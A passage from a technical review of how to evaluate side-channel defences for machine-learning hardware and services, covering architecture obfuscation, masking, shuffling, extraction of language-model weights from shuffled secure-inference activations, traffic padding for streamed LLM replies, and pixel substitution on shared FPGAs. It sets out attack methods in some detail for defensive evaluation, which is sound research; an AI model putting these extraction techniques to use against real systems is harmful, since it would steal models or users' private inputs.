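Even with a complete *L*, a test can only show how well the attacks in it perform. In *Defensive ML*, Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues (2023) point out that the real leakage depends on the best possible classifier, the program an attacker trains to infer a secret from a signal, but there are infinitely many classifiers to try. They therefore trained several types on defended signals and reported the most successful. They describe the result as an estimate that does not guarantee an absolute level of security.

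The history of NeurObfuscator, a tool that disguises a network's architecture by changing its layers, shows how far off such an estimate can be. In 2021, *NeurObfuscator* tested the tool against exact traces as the worst case. A profiling program on the graphics processor supplied accurate counts of clock cycles, memory accesses and cache use, whereas a real attacker would get noisy ones. The attack consisted of neural networks, called predictors, that turned a trace into a list of layers and were trained on data from thousands of randomly generated networks.

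The score was the layer error rate, which is the number of layers to insert, delete or replace to correct the predicted list, divided by the true number of layers. On ordinary random networks, the predictors with access to all three kinds of count had error rates of 0.013 or less. After the tool disguised ResNet-18, an image classifier, the error rate was 2.44, or 44 corrections for 18 layers. The disguise made the network only 2% slower.

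The predictors' training data contained no disguised networks, and the tool chose its changes by searching for those that raised these same predictors' error. The high score is good evidence that the search worked, but little evidence of how well the disguise would work against an attacker who expects it.

A year later, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues built an attack for that situation in *NeuroUnlock* (2022). They assumed that the attacker has a copy of the tool and can disguise any number of networks with it. They generated random networks, disguised them, and extracted the disguised layer lists from the traces. They then trained a translation model, like those used for human languages, to turn each disguised list back into the original.

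The translation reduced the average layer error rate from 0.62 to 0.2 on 200 new random networks, and from 0.64 to 0.31 on a group of standard classifiers. The recovered architectures were also more useful for making adversarial examples. For one classifier, examples made with the disguised architecture fooled the original 0.3% of the time, while those made with the recovered architecture fooled it about 52% of the time on average. Ahmadi and colleagues used the same profiling program as the earlier evaluation, so both attackers had accurate traces, and the improvement came from training the attack on disguised networks.

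Ahmadi and colleagues also proposed a replacement, ReDLock, which chooses its changes at random so that there is less of a pattern to learn. On random networks, their attack lowered the error rate for ReDLock only from 0.74 to 0.6. This is more encouraging than the result for NeurObfuscator, but it comes from one attack by the designers of the defence. They also write that an error rate should be close to 1 or higher to be safe, and ReDLock's is below that even before the translation step.

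If the secret is small enough, an evaluator doesn't have to guess how strong the attack is. When a weight has 16 possible values, a program can calculate the exact leakage of each one and keep all those that fit the readings, as in the earlier tables of candidate weights. No attack on those readings can rule out more candidates. For a masked value, an evaluator can use a limit like the one Cheng and colleagues derived for the same purpose. A whole network has far too many combinations of weights to list, so evaluators must rely on the strongest attacks they can build.

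### An attack that works better with noise

Kim and colleagues also reported that adding artificial noise to the training traces made some neural networks much better at recovering encryption keys, which seems to contradict the whole argument.

The most striking case was a smartcard protected by random delays. With 4,096 training traces and no added noise, the attack needed 1,600 traces from the target to rank the correct value of a key byte 20th out of 256 on average. With added noise, it needed 3. With about twice as many training traces, it needed 600 without added noise and 2 with it.

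The noise helped by improving the training, which is consistent with exact readings always being at least as good as noisy ones. Kim and colleagues added noise only during training, and the attack itself used the target's traces as they were. A neural network trained on few examples tends to overfit, meaning that it memorises their accidental details and then performs badly on new traces. Random noise changes those details each time the network processes an example, so the network has to learn patterns that survive the noise.

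The data-processing inequality concerns the best possible attack, and an overfitted network is far from that. An attacker with noise-free traces can also add noise to them, as the simulation argument allows. The other results fit this explanation. On the smartcard, the advantage from noise shrank as the number of training traces grew, and the largest amount of noise gave the worst average results. On the masked chip, noise helped with some training set sizes and hurt with others.

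When a network trained on noise-free traces fails to break a defence, the cause may be poor training rather than a good defence. Evaluators should therefore try adding noise when they train the attack. Repeating the evaluation at several noise levels is a useful check, because if the attack does clearly better with noise, the noise-free attack was too weak and its failure is not evidence for the defence.

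### Traces, inputs and knowledge

The inequality compares exact and noisy readings from the same runs, so a few exact traces can still reveal less than many noisy ones. In the earlier example with a secret weight of 3, one exact reading with input 5 leaves five candidates. The chip in that example has no defence, so an attacker who takes many noisy readings with input 5 and many with input 7 can average each set and narrow the candidates to three.

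The number of traces matters even more for a defence that leaks a little on each run. Suppose an evaluator has proved that one trace can improve the attacker's chance of guessing the secret by at most 1%, a factor of 1.01. If the chip draws fresh random numbers on each run, the factors multiply, so the limit after 1,000 traces is an improvement of about 21,000 times. An actual attack may achieve far less, but the proof for one trace does not rule out an improvement that large.

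The evaluator's attacker also needs inputs at least as informative as those a real attacker could choose. Ding's and Casalino's groups both assumed an attacker who can feed the chip any image. A noise-free test on a fixed set of ordinary photographs might miss weights that such an attacker could recover with specially designed images.

Knowledge and equipment can make up for a lot of noise. Casalino and colleagues' attacker needed to know the code well enough to recognise its three paths, and Ahmadi and colleagues' attacker needed a copy of the obfuscation tool. Li and colleagues' attack succeeded on noisy traces where a noise-free attack had failed, but it needed a second, identical device. An evaluator who gives the attacker noise-free traces but withholds the design, the tool or a second device may therefore not have tested the worst case.

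### What a pass and a fail allow an evaluator to conclude

A defence passes a noise-free test when the attacker cannot recover the secret within the trace budget. The strength of this result depends mainly on how the evaluator chose the attack. If the evaluator calculated the best possible attack, or proved a limit on all attacks, then no attacker with noisy readings of the same leakage and no greater resources can do better. If the evaluator only tried some attacks, the result applies only to those attacks.

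Either way, the pass covers only the kinds of leakage included in *L*. Even a proof about the Hamming weights of MACPruning's running sums would not have covered the segment lengths. For a pass to be useful to others, the evaluator has to state the leakage model, the number of traces, the attacker's knowledge and choice of inputs, and the attacks tried.

A fail is less sensitive than a pass to the choice of attack. One successful attack is enough, even if it is not the best possible, provided that the evaluator has not accidentally given it secret information such as the masks or the shuffle order. A fail shows that the defence does not hide the secret from an attacker who can read *L* exactly. Any protection the defence gives a real chip comes from noise, or from the chip leaking less than the leakage model assumes.

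A defence that fails this test may still be useful. MACPruning aims to make an attacker collect many more traces, and an evaluator cannot learn from a noise-free success how many more a real attacker needs. That number depends on the noise, so the evaluator has to measure it in a separate test with a realistic amount of noise. Any protection that depends on noise can weaken later if an attacker collects more traces or buys a better probe.

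## Which defences a noise-free test can judge

Whether a defence can pass a noise-free test depends on where its protection comes from. Constant-time code and full padding make the side channel look the same whatever the secret is, so even noise-free traces reveal nothing about it. Masking and shuffling mostly make existing noise harder to overcome. Béguinot, Cheng and colleagues call this "noise amplification" in *Formal Security Proofs via Doeblin Coefficients*. Without noise, such a defence may fail even if it is well built.

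### Defences that remove the dependence on the secret

Suppose an activation function takes exactly 40 clock cycles for every input. An attacker who times it perfectly reads 40 on every run, so the timing reveals nothing about the input. In the earlier notation, *L* does not depend on *X*, so the mutual information is zero for any number of traces.

This pass applies only to timing. To avoid a branch, constant-time code often creates a pattern of all 0s or all 1s, depending on the secret, and uses it to select one of two results. This keeps the running time constant, but a 4-bit pattern has a Hamming weight of 0 in one case and 4 in the other, so a single exact power reading reveals which result was selected. *Towards Automated Detection of Single-Trace Side-Channel Vulnerabilities in Constant-Time Cryptographic Code* (2023) looks for power leaks that remain in constant-time programs.

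The equivalent for network traffic is to pad every packet to the same size and send packets at a fixed rate. McDonald and Bar Or describe this as strong protection that uses a lot of bandwidth and adds a lot of delay. An observer can then learn only how many packets the reply needed. That number can still reveal something about the content, and McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work in which the length of a reply helped an attacker infer the language of a translation. To pass a noise-free test completely, the service would also have to pad every reply to the same total length.

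### Why XOR masking fails without noise

The usual form of masking splits a secret *s* into *d* random shares that give *s* when combined with XOR. In each bit position, the number of shares holding a 1 is even if the secret has a 0 there, and odd if it has a 1. Adding up all the positions gives

$$\mathrm{HW}(s_1) + \mathrm{HW}(s_2) + \dots + \mathrm{HW}(s_d) \equiv \mathrm{HW}(s) \pmod 2$$

An attacker who reads the exact Hamming weight of every share therefore learns from one trace whether the secret has an even or odd number of 1 bits. In the earlier example, the chip split 1011 into 0110 and 1101, whose weights add up to 5. With three shares, it might use 0110, 1110 and 0011, whose weights add up to 7. Both totals are odd, like the weight of 1011. Adding shares does not prevent this leak, because the rule holds for every *d*.

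Noise changes this. Suppose each reading has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ. The attacker adds the *d* readings to get a total *Y* and calculates cos(π*Y*), which is 1 when *Y* is an even whole number and −1 when it is odd. Over many traces of the same secret, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\pi Y)] = (-1)^{\mathrm{HW}(s)} \, e^{-d\pi^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The sign gives the parity, and the exponential gives the strength of the signal. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of traces, so the number needed grows with the inverse square of the signal. The table shows this growth for σ = 0.5, which is half the difference that one bit makes. One share means no masking.

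| Shares | Signal without noise | Signal with σ = 0.5 | Traces needed with noise (relative scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.085 | 140 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.025 | 1,640 |

Each extra share multiplies the number of traces the attacker needs by about 12. With σ = 0.1, the factor would be only 1.1, so a masking scheme that is strong on a noisy chip can be nearly useless on one with little noise.

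These figures describe one statistic, not the best possible attack. *Effective and Efficient Masking with Low Noise Using Small-Mersenne-Prime Ciphers* (Masure, Méaux and colleagues, 2023) calculates the mutual information between an 8-bit secret and the readings of up to six shares. When the noise is large, doubling its variance divides the information by about 2 to the power *d*. The parity signal shrinks much faster than that, so an attacker facing heavy noise would use a different statistic.

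When the noise is small, their curves for XOR masking show no benefit from adding shares. They explain that, as the number of shares grows, the exact Hamming weights leave *n* − 1 bits of uncertainty about an *n*-bit secret, because they still reveal its parity.

### Masking that survives without noise

A different kind of masking, called prime-field masking, can still help when the attacker has exact readings. Its shares add up to the secret modulo a prime number, so the chip keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by the prime. Modulo 7, the chip can split the secret 3 into 5 and 5, because 10 leaves a remainder of 3, or into 4 and 6. The shares' Hamming weights add up to 4 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the parity of the total no longer reveals the secret.

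The difference arises because some sets of values are closed under XOR. For example, XORing two values that each have an even number of 1 bits always gives another such value, so the parities of the shares determine the parity of the secret. Under addition modulo a prime, the only closed sets are zero alone and the full set. *Maximal Leakage of Masked Implementations Using Mrs. Gerber's Lemma for Min-Entropy* gives this property as a reason for studying masking with primes.

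A calculation for very small secrets shows the effect. The table gives the average information that one set of exact Hamming weights reveals about a random secret. The secret is a value from 0 to 7 for XOR and from 0 to 6 for addition modulo 7.

| Shares | XOR masking (bits) | Addition modulo 7 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.18 |

The XOR column approaches 1 bit and stays there, while each extra share in the other column removes about two thirds of the information.

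Whether extra shares help also depends on the leakage model. Masure and colleagues also tested addition modulo a power of 2. Extra shares helped against an attacker who reads Hamming weights, but not against one who reads the last bit of each share, because the last bit of the sum is the XOR of those bits. Masking modulo a prime improved with extra shares in both cases. It would still fail against an attacker who reads each share completely, since that attacker can add the shares.

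Measurements of encryption programs on a microcontroller and encryption circuits on an FPGA confirmed the advantage. In some cases, the prime version was orders of magnitude more secure than XOR masking, although each share leaked the same amount of information. A noise-free test can therefore distinguish between masking schemes. But if an XOR-masked chip fails, the evaluator learns only what the parity rule already predicts.

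### The probing and noisy-leakage models

Proofs about masking usually rely on other models of the attacker. In 2003, Ishai and colleagues proved masking secure in the probing model, where the attacker reads exact values at up to *t* places in the circuit and sees nothing else. A secret split into *d* shares stays hidden from an attacker with *d* − 1 probes, because any *d* − 1 shares together are random.

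In the noisy-leakage model, which Prouff and Rivain formalised in 2013, the attacker gets a noisy reading from every place. A noise-free attacker is outside both models because it gets an exact reading from every place, even if that reading is only a Hamming weight.

Duc, Dziembowski and Faust (2014), in *Unifying Leakage Models*, linked the two models by showing that security against probes implies security against sufficiently noisy leakage. The argument has three steps:

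1. Imagine a simulator that receives each value in full with probability *p* and otherwise receives nothing. If the real reading is noisy enough, the simulator can produce readings with the same statistics even when *p* is small.
2. If *p* is small enough for the size of the circuit, the simulator almost never receives more than *t* values.
3. Because the scheme resists *t* probes, those values reveal nothing about the secret. The simulated readings therefore reveal nothing either, and neither do the real ones.

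Béguinot and colleagues found the smallest *p* that works for a given kind of reading *y* of a value *x*:

$$p = 1 - \sum_y \min_x P(y \mid x)$$

For example, if noise flips a one-bit reading 10% of the time, *p* is 0.8. The simulator receives the true bit 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it is right 90% of the time, as often as the real reading. If noise flips the reading 45% of the time, *p* is 0.1. With three shares, the chance that the simulator receives all of them is about 51% when *p* is 0.8 and 0.1% when *p* is 0.1.

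Without noise, *p* is 1 even if the attacker reads only Hamming weights, because each Hamming weight is impossible for some values and so every minimum in the formula is zero. The theorem then gives no guarantee, just as if every share were fully exposed. Prime-field masking still protects the secret here, but an evaluator has to show that with a separate calculation.

Béguinot and colleagues report errors in several published proofs of masking's security under noisy leakage, including one by Prouff and Rivain, but say the results may still be true. They also correct minor errors in a step of the proof by Duc and colleagues.

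The probing model can help an evaluator find faults that an expected failure in a noise-free test would hide. *Mitigating Power Side Channels during Compilation* (2019) gives an example. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, may place two shares in the same register one after the other. When 1101 overwrites 0110, three bits change, which is the Hamming weight of the secret 1011. The number of changed bits equals this weight whatever the mask, so an attacker can average away the noise and read the weight directly.

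An XOR-masked chip fails a noise-free test whether or not a fault recombines its shares. A noise sweep, which repeats the test at several noise levels starting from zero, can distinguish the two cases. If the two shares stay separate and there is plenty of noise, doubling the noise variance should roughly quadruple the number of traces the attacker needs. If the number only doubles, something in the chip is probably recombining the shares.

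### Shuffling

Suppose a chip shuffles the 100 multiplications of a neuron. An attacker who watches one moment in the trace finds the target multiplication there in only 1 run out of 100. The signal falls to a hundredth, so the attack needs about 10,000 times as many traces. Brosch and colleagues describe this quadratic growth as the main benefit of shuffling. If the attacker instead adds up all 100 readings, the sum always includes the target but also 100 readings' worth of noise, so the attack needs only about 100 times as many traces.

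With exact readings and a free choice of inputs, the attacker can avoid the penalty by setting every input to zero except one. Then 99 of the products are zero and have a Hamming weight of 0. If the remaining input is 5 and the model multiplies it by a weight of 3, the product is 15, which has a Hamming weight of 4. The attacker sees a single 4 among the zeros, wherever shuffling puts it. Shuffling therefore fails this test, but the failure does not show whether a real attacker would need 100 or 10,000 times as many traces.

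Noise-free analysis is more informative about how the chip chooses the order. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that attacking a shuffled network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons would take about 47 million measurements. That estimate assumes the order stays secret.

Software usually shuffles with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which goes through a list from the end. At each position *i*, counting from zero, it draws a random number *r*, divides it by *i* + 1, and swaps item *i* with item *j*, where *j* is the remainder. Earlier researchers had shown that the power consumption of this division reveals *j*. An attacker can then undo the swaps to put the pieces of the trace back in order, and attack them as if there were no shuffling.

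Puškáč and colleagues hide the remainder during the division by multiplying *r* by a secret random number, then undo the multiplication without dividing. On a microcontroller, their version took 4% longer than the original shuffling for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49% longer for 1,000. Their security argument concerns the division, but the program still uses the unmasked *j* when it swaps the items, so a noise-free test should also give the attacker the Hamming weight of *j* at that point. The Hamming weight reveals only part of the information about each *j*, but a test without it could miss a leak.

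### Shuffled values that an attacker reads exactly

In some systems, the attacker receives shuffled values with almost no noise. Secure inference lets a client use a server's model without the server seeing the client's input or the client seeing the weights. Running the whole model under encryption is slow, mostly because of the non-linear steps between layers. Some designs therefore let the client calculate those steps on unencrypted intermediate values, called activations, which the server first shuffles to protect its weights. This is a leak in the protocol rather than a physical side channel, but it tests shuffling in the same way.

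A list of just 100 activations has about 10^157 possible orders, too many to guess. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can instead match activations across runs. The client sends the same prompt repeatedly. Each run gives the activations in a new order, but their values differ only by tiny random rounding errors from the protocol's arithmetic. If one run gives 0.310, −1.200 and 0.870, and the next gives 0.871, 0.309 and −1.201, the matching values are obvious.

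After matching the values, the client has many slightly different inputs and outputs for each layer. The weights connect them through linear equations, which the client can solve. The rounding errors help because identical runs would only repeat the same equation.

In tests on the small language models Pythia-70m and GPT-2, the attack mismatched fewer than 2% of the values. Li, Wang and colleagues estimate that the queries cost less than a dollar per model. The client recovers the weights in an unknown order, but a network works the same if its neurons are reordered and their connections are changed to match. On a measure of how badly a model predicts text, the original GPT-2 scored 21.11 and the copy initially scored 47.92. After at most six minutes of further training, the copy scored 21.15.

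*Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) attacks SAFHIRE, a design that combines shuffling with the small random errors its encryption produces. For decryption to work, each error has to be less than half the gap between neighbouring permitted values. If the permitted values are multiples of 0.25 and the client reads 0.56, the true value must be 0.5. The client can therefore remove the errors by rounding each reading to the nearest permitted value.

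The client then sends an input of all zeros, followed by one input for each position, with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. Apart from a constant term, the response to each of these later inputs is one column of the layer's weights, with its entries shuffled. The attack recovered these columns without error for all 21 layers of an image classifier, ResNet-20, using 5,712 queries. Kim and Lee recover less than Li and Wang's group, because they learn which values are in each column but not which values in different columns belong to the same row. This does not give them a working copy of the classifier, but it was enough to tell apart all 20 versions they had trained.

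They also tested larger errors. At 100 times the limit for correct decryption, the attack still identified all 20 versions, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 82.2%. At 1,000 times the limit, the attack identified only one, but accuracy fell to 59.0%. The tests don't show whether some level between the two would protect the model with an acceptable loss of accuracy.

### Parallel hardware

A noise-free trace still includes the power drawn by other units on the chip. An evaluator can separate the effect of this power from that of measurement noise by comparing noise-free simulations with measurements.

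Brosch and colleagues made this comparison for their accelerator, whose units all multiply the same input. In their noise-free simulation, CPA on the total power stopped working at about 15 parallel units. On a real FPGA, with 100,000 traces, it failed at eight. A chip with ten units would therefore have resisted the attack in the laboratory only because of noise and other physical effects, and an attacker with better equipment might break it.

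Brosch and colleagues conclude that designs with more than 15 such units don't need masking if the attacker can measure only the total power. The simulation supports only the narrower conclusion that this form of CPA fails. CPA guesses the weights of one unit and treats the rest as noise, but the other units' power draw isn't random, because it depends on known inputs and fixed weights. With 16 units and 8-bit weights, there are 2^128 possible weight combinations for each multiplication. That is too many to try one by one, but a better attack may not need to try them all. For example, Li, Tiwari and Orshansky's attack on a nine-unit accelerator used a second device to subtract the power draw of units whose weights it had already recovered.

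An attacker can also get around the problem by moving a small electromagnetic probe close to the chip, where it can pick up signals from a few units and little from the others. Brosch and colleagues recommend masking or shuffling as additional protection against such probes.

### Noise that the defence adds

A noise-free trace also includes the random power that a defence's extra circuits draw, because any probe near the chip would pick it up. Suppose these circuits add a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 bits to each reading. One trace then reveals little about a Hamming weight, but an attacker who can repeat the same run 2,500 times and average the readings can reduce the error to 0.1 bits and read the weight. The trace count from a noise-free test is useful here because a real attacker using the same method would need at least as many traces.

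*AdvProtego*, by Yan, Chang and colleagues, adds calculated noise instead of random noise. The noise turns the trace into an adversarial example for the neural network that an attacker uses to list the model's layers. The defender trains a similar attack network, calculates one pattern of changes that misleads it across many traces, and produces that pattern while the protected model runs. On an FPGA, extra oscillator circuits produce the pattern by drawing power. On a graphics processor, dummy programs read and write memory, and on an ordinary processor, the defence makes extra calls to library functions.

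With the calculated noise, the attacker's layer error rate was 115% to 157%, depending on the hardware and the dataset. With the earlier noise-adding defences that Yan and colleagues tested on the FPGA, it was 49% to 95%. The calculated noise also worked against four attack networks that differed from the defender's own.

The evidence is weaker for an attacker who knows about the defence. On the graphics processor, three kinds of filtering reduced the error rate from 157% to 123%, 96% and 89% respectively. Yan and colleagues call this a marginal improvement, although the best filter removed more than two fifths of the errors. They also tried standard protections against adversarial examples, such as resizing the trace, with little success. None of these attackers trained on traces recorded with the defence running, which had greatly weakened NeurObfuscator.

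A noise-free attacker with that training would be a particularly demanding test, because the defence does not draw a new random pattern on each run. If the pattern is fixed and simply adds to the readings, an attacker who learns it can subtract it to recover the original trace. Yan and colleagues separately tested adding Gaussian noise to the traces, but that experiment does not show whether the defence would withstand this attacker. They varied the noise's mean, which shifts all the readings together, rather than its spread. Adding a fresh random component to the pattern on every run would make it harder to subtract, but the attacker could then try to average that component away.

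### Padding, batching and packet injection

In tests on network traffic, packet sizes are already nearly noise-free. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences with GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and the defences helped it relatively little. The scores use the same measure as before, where 100% is a perfect result for the attacker.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
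|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Random padding hides the length of a single token better than the pattern of a whole reply. If the service adds between 1 and 16 random bytes to each packet, the padding has a standard deviation of about 4.6 bytes. The average padding over 100 packets has a standard deviation of only about 0.46 bytes, so an observer who knows the padding rule can still estimate the average token length well. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that cumulative packet sizes, together with timing, explain why their attack still worked.

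Batching helped most other models more than it helped GPT-4o mini, and McDonald and Bar Or found that batches of five or more removed most of the risk in their simulations. Among services that already sent tokens in groups, one of Alibaba's Qwen models sent about 4.4 tokens at a time and still had a score of 99.1%, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 and had a score of 83.5%. These services differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

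Packet injection adds fake packets at random intervals. When the classifier used only packet sizes, injection reduced its score from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini but made no useful difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash. It also doubled or tripled traffic.

None of the three removes the dependence on the secret as full padding does, so their value depends on how good the attacker's classifier is. The timing results also contain real noise, since the researchers recorded when packets arrived after crossing the internet. To remove it, an evaluator could record when the server sends each packet, after batching and injection. An observer close to the server might see nearly the same times.

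### What to keep in the test and what to remove

For all these defences, a noise-free test should remove only measurement error and keep any randomness that the defence or the computation creates. The table shows how this rule applies to each defence.

| Defence | What the evaluator must keep | What the attacker would wrongly receive without it |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Fresh random shares on every run | The leakage of the unmasked secret |
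| Shuffling | A fresh order on every run | Readings already matched to their weights |
| Added power noise | The power that the extra circuits draw | The trace of an undefended chip |
| Random padding | The random length of each packet's filler | The true token lengths |
| Parallel units | The power of all the units together | A separate trace for each unit |

Some defences only weaken the signal and add no randomness. Metal shielding, for instance, might reduce every electromagnetic reading to a tenth. An attacker with exact readings can multiply them by ten to recover the originals, so shielding always fails a noise-free test. The evaluator can only judge shielding by adding realistic measurement noise and counting how many more traces the attack needs with the shield in place.

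## A defence tested both ways: pixel substitution on a shared chip

Etim and colleagues tested a defence for image classifiers twice, once with noise-free readings calculated in software and once with measurements from a real chip. On the chip, the defence cut the attacker's correct answers by more than half. The same setting hardly affected the attacker in the noise-free test, but it badly damaged some of the classifiers.

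### The attack

The classifier runs on one part of an FPGA, and the attacker controls another part. The two circuits share no memory but draw power from the same supply. The attacker wants to learn what the input image shows, for example whether a medical scan looks malignant. Amazon still rents each FPGA to one customer at a time, so the study concerns cloud services that may share chips in future.

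The attacker can measure voltage without a probe by using ordinary FPGA logic as a sensor called a time-to-digital converter. *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (Moini, Tian and colleagues, 2020) describes a sensor that sends a signal into a chain of 256 stages on each clock tick and records how many it has passed by the next tick. When the victim's circuit draws more power, the supply voltage drops slightly, every stage slows down and the signal passes fewer stages.

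The study uses two leakage models, and the defence targets the one in which readings follow each pixel's Hamming weight. Under this model, the attacker gets an image with nine levels that do not follow brightness. For example, brightness values of 127 and 128 look almost identical, but their Hamming weights are 7 and 1.

Ordinary classifiers are not trained on such images, so Etim and colleagues trained their own. They converted about 1.28 million training photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, to Hamming weights. The models learned poorly from values between 0 and 8, so the researchers multiplied each value by 31 to spread the range from 0 to 248. They trained five types of network, from the older VGG-19 to the more recent ConvNeXt and ViT-L/16, a vision transformer.

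### The substitution table

The defence changes each pixel before the victim's classifier processes it. A fixed table gives every value *i* a replacement *j* with a different Hamming weight, at most 30, 60 or 90 levels away. This limit is the budget. Among the permitted replacements, the table uses the one with the largest value of

$$\frac{|j-i|}{|\mathrm{HW}(j)-\mathrm{HW}(i)|}$$

With a budget of 30, a pixel of 100 becomes 130. In binary, 1100100 becomes 10000010, so the Hamming weight falls from 3 to 2. Black (0) becomes 16 and white (255) becomes 239. The picture has less contrast, but people can still recognise it easily.

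The formula favours large changes in brightness and small changes in Hamming weight, which is the opposite of what the defender needs. The attacker sees only Hamming weights, and the table changes each of them by exactly one level. The victim's classifier relies on brightness, which the table changes by an average of 29.0, 58.4 or 87.5 levels, depending on the budget.

### The noise-free test

For the noise-free test, Etim and colleagues calculated the exact Hamming weights of 50,000 ImageNet photographs that had not been used to train the attacker's models. Without the defence, these models identified the right category for 58.6% to 74.2% of the photographs, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The researchers then applied the substitution table to the same photographs and repeated the test.

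They also tested an adaptive attacker, who knows the table and trains on substituted images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on defences against adversarial examples, says that anyone proposing a defence must attempt such an attack. The attacker trained each model for three more passes through the training photographs, this time with the defence applied.

| Attacker's model | No defence | Budget 30 | Budget 60 | Budget 90 | Budget 90, retrained |
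|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 63.6% | 60.6% | 60.4% | 52.9% | 54.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 68.2% | 65.7% | 66.1% | 58.8% | 62.0% |
| MobileNet V3 | 58.6% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 48.4% | 54.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 59.3% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 45.5% | 56.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 74.2% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 66.6% | 71.5% |

At budget 30, the defence lowered the attacker's result by only 2 to 5 percentage points, even without retraining. It had a clear effect only at budget 90, and retraining reversed part of that effect for every model. Retraining helped most for ViT-L/16, where the result rose from 45.5% to 56.5%.

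At the two smaller budgets, retraining made VGG-19 and ResNeXt-101 up to 3.2 points worse. An attacker can avoid this loss by keeping the old model, so it does not count in the defence's favour. The drop also suggests that three passes of retraining were too few, since the original training had taken 90 or more. An attacker free to choose the best model would use the retrained ConvNeXt, which scored 73.4% at budgets 30 and 60. Its accuracy was never more than 3 points below the 74.2% it scored without the defence.

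The result fits earlier findings on obscured images. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) showed that neural networks could recognise faces, objects and handwritten digits after blurring or mosaicing. It advised designers to measure how much a good recognition program can still infer from an obscured image, instead of relying on whether people can make it out.

The victim lost much more than the attacker. The next table gives the accuracy of ordinary classifiers on the same 50,000 photographs.

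| Victim's model | No defence | Budget 30 | Budget 60 | Budget 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 28.5% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 55.3% | 10.9% | 5.8% |
| MobileNet V3 | 74.1% | 43.4% | 14.0% | 14.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.7% | 67.6% | 25.2% | 23.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 84.1% | 73.2% | 45.7% | 49.8% |

At budget 30, an attacker using VGG-19 would identify 60.6% of the images, and a victim using VGG-19 only 28.5%. At the two larger budgets, every retrained attacker did better than every victim.

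This comparison is unfair to the victim, because Etim and colleagues retrained only the attacker's models. A retrained victim should be able to do at least as well as a retrained attacker, since it receives the substituted pixels and could calculate their Hamming weights itself. For VGG-19 at budget 90, its accuracy would then be about 55% instead of 2.4%. The defence would still reduce the victim's accuracy, but probably by much less than the table suggests.

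### The hardware test

The measured attack ran on a small FPGA board. The sensor's memory could hold only enough readings for half an image, so the victim processed each image twice and the researchers joined the halves by hand. Measuring one image took about 33 minutes, almost all of it spent transferring data from the board. The researchers therefore used only nine images: three mostly black-and-white ones with the highest contrast, three colourful ones with high contrast, and three with low contrast.

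They classified the measured images with seven versions of the attacker's five networks, because they had saved VGG-19 and ViT-L/16 at two stages of training. None of the seven recognised any of the low-contrast images, even without the defence. The numbers of correct classifications for the other six images were as follows.

| Image | Correct without the defence | Correct with the defence |
|---|---|---|
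| High contrast 1 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| High contrast 2 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| High contrast 3 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Colour 1 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Colour 2 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Colour 3 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Total | 16 of 42 | 6 of 42 |

Etim and colleagues do not state the budget next to these results, but it was almost certainly 30. They show the same six images at budget 30 and describe 60 and 90 as stronger settings.

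By this count, the defence removed 63% of the attacker's correct answers. In the noise-free test at budget 30, without retraining, it removed between 3% and 9%. An evaluator with only the measurements could easily have concluded that the defence worked well.

### How much the six images can show

The total of 42 makes the hardware test look larger than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, explains that results from related questions are not independent. If the results within a group of related questions always agree, the group counts as one observation. Here, the results for each image form a group. For instance, the two versions of VGG-19 succeeded and failed on the same undefended images.

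It is therefore better to compare results for the same image with and without the defence. On average, the defence reduced the number of correct answers per image by 1.67 out of a possible 7, or 24 percentage points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error for paired comparisons. With only six images, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 52 points to a gain of 4, so the measurements are compatible with the loss of 2 to 5 points in the noise-free test. Even this wide interval assumes that the images are a random sample, but the researchers chose them for their contrast.

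Nearly all the drop came from the three colour images, which went from 10 correct answers to 1. The three mostly black-and-white images went from 6 to 5. Results for larger budgets are also erratic. The third high-contrast image had 3 correct answers without the defence, 3 at budget 30, 1 at budget 60 and 3 at budget 90. If the defence were causing most of the failures, a larger budget should not have helped the attacker.

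### Noise in the measured images

Measurement noise may also have made the defence look better. Moini and colleagues attacked a simpler network that recognises handwritten digits, and tested what happens when the black background's pixel value changes from 0 to 1. This invisible change raises the background's Hamming weight from 0 to 1. The correlation between the original and recovered images fell from 0.75 to 0.46 on one board, even though the attack averaged over 6,000 runs, and from 0.71 to 0.59 on another. These figures are from before the researchers filtered the recovered images, which reduced the losses.

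The substitution table makes a similar change. Black and white have Hamming weights of 0 and 8 before substitution, and 1 and 7 afterwards, so the difference the sensor has to detect shrinks by a quarter. This hinders an attacker with a noisy sensor but not one with exact readings. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the substitution would then have weakened the attack most on the mostly black-and-white images.

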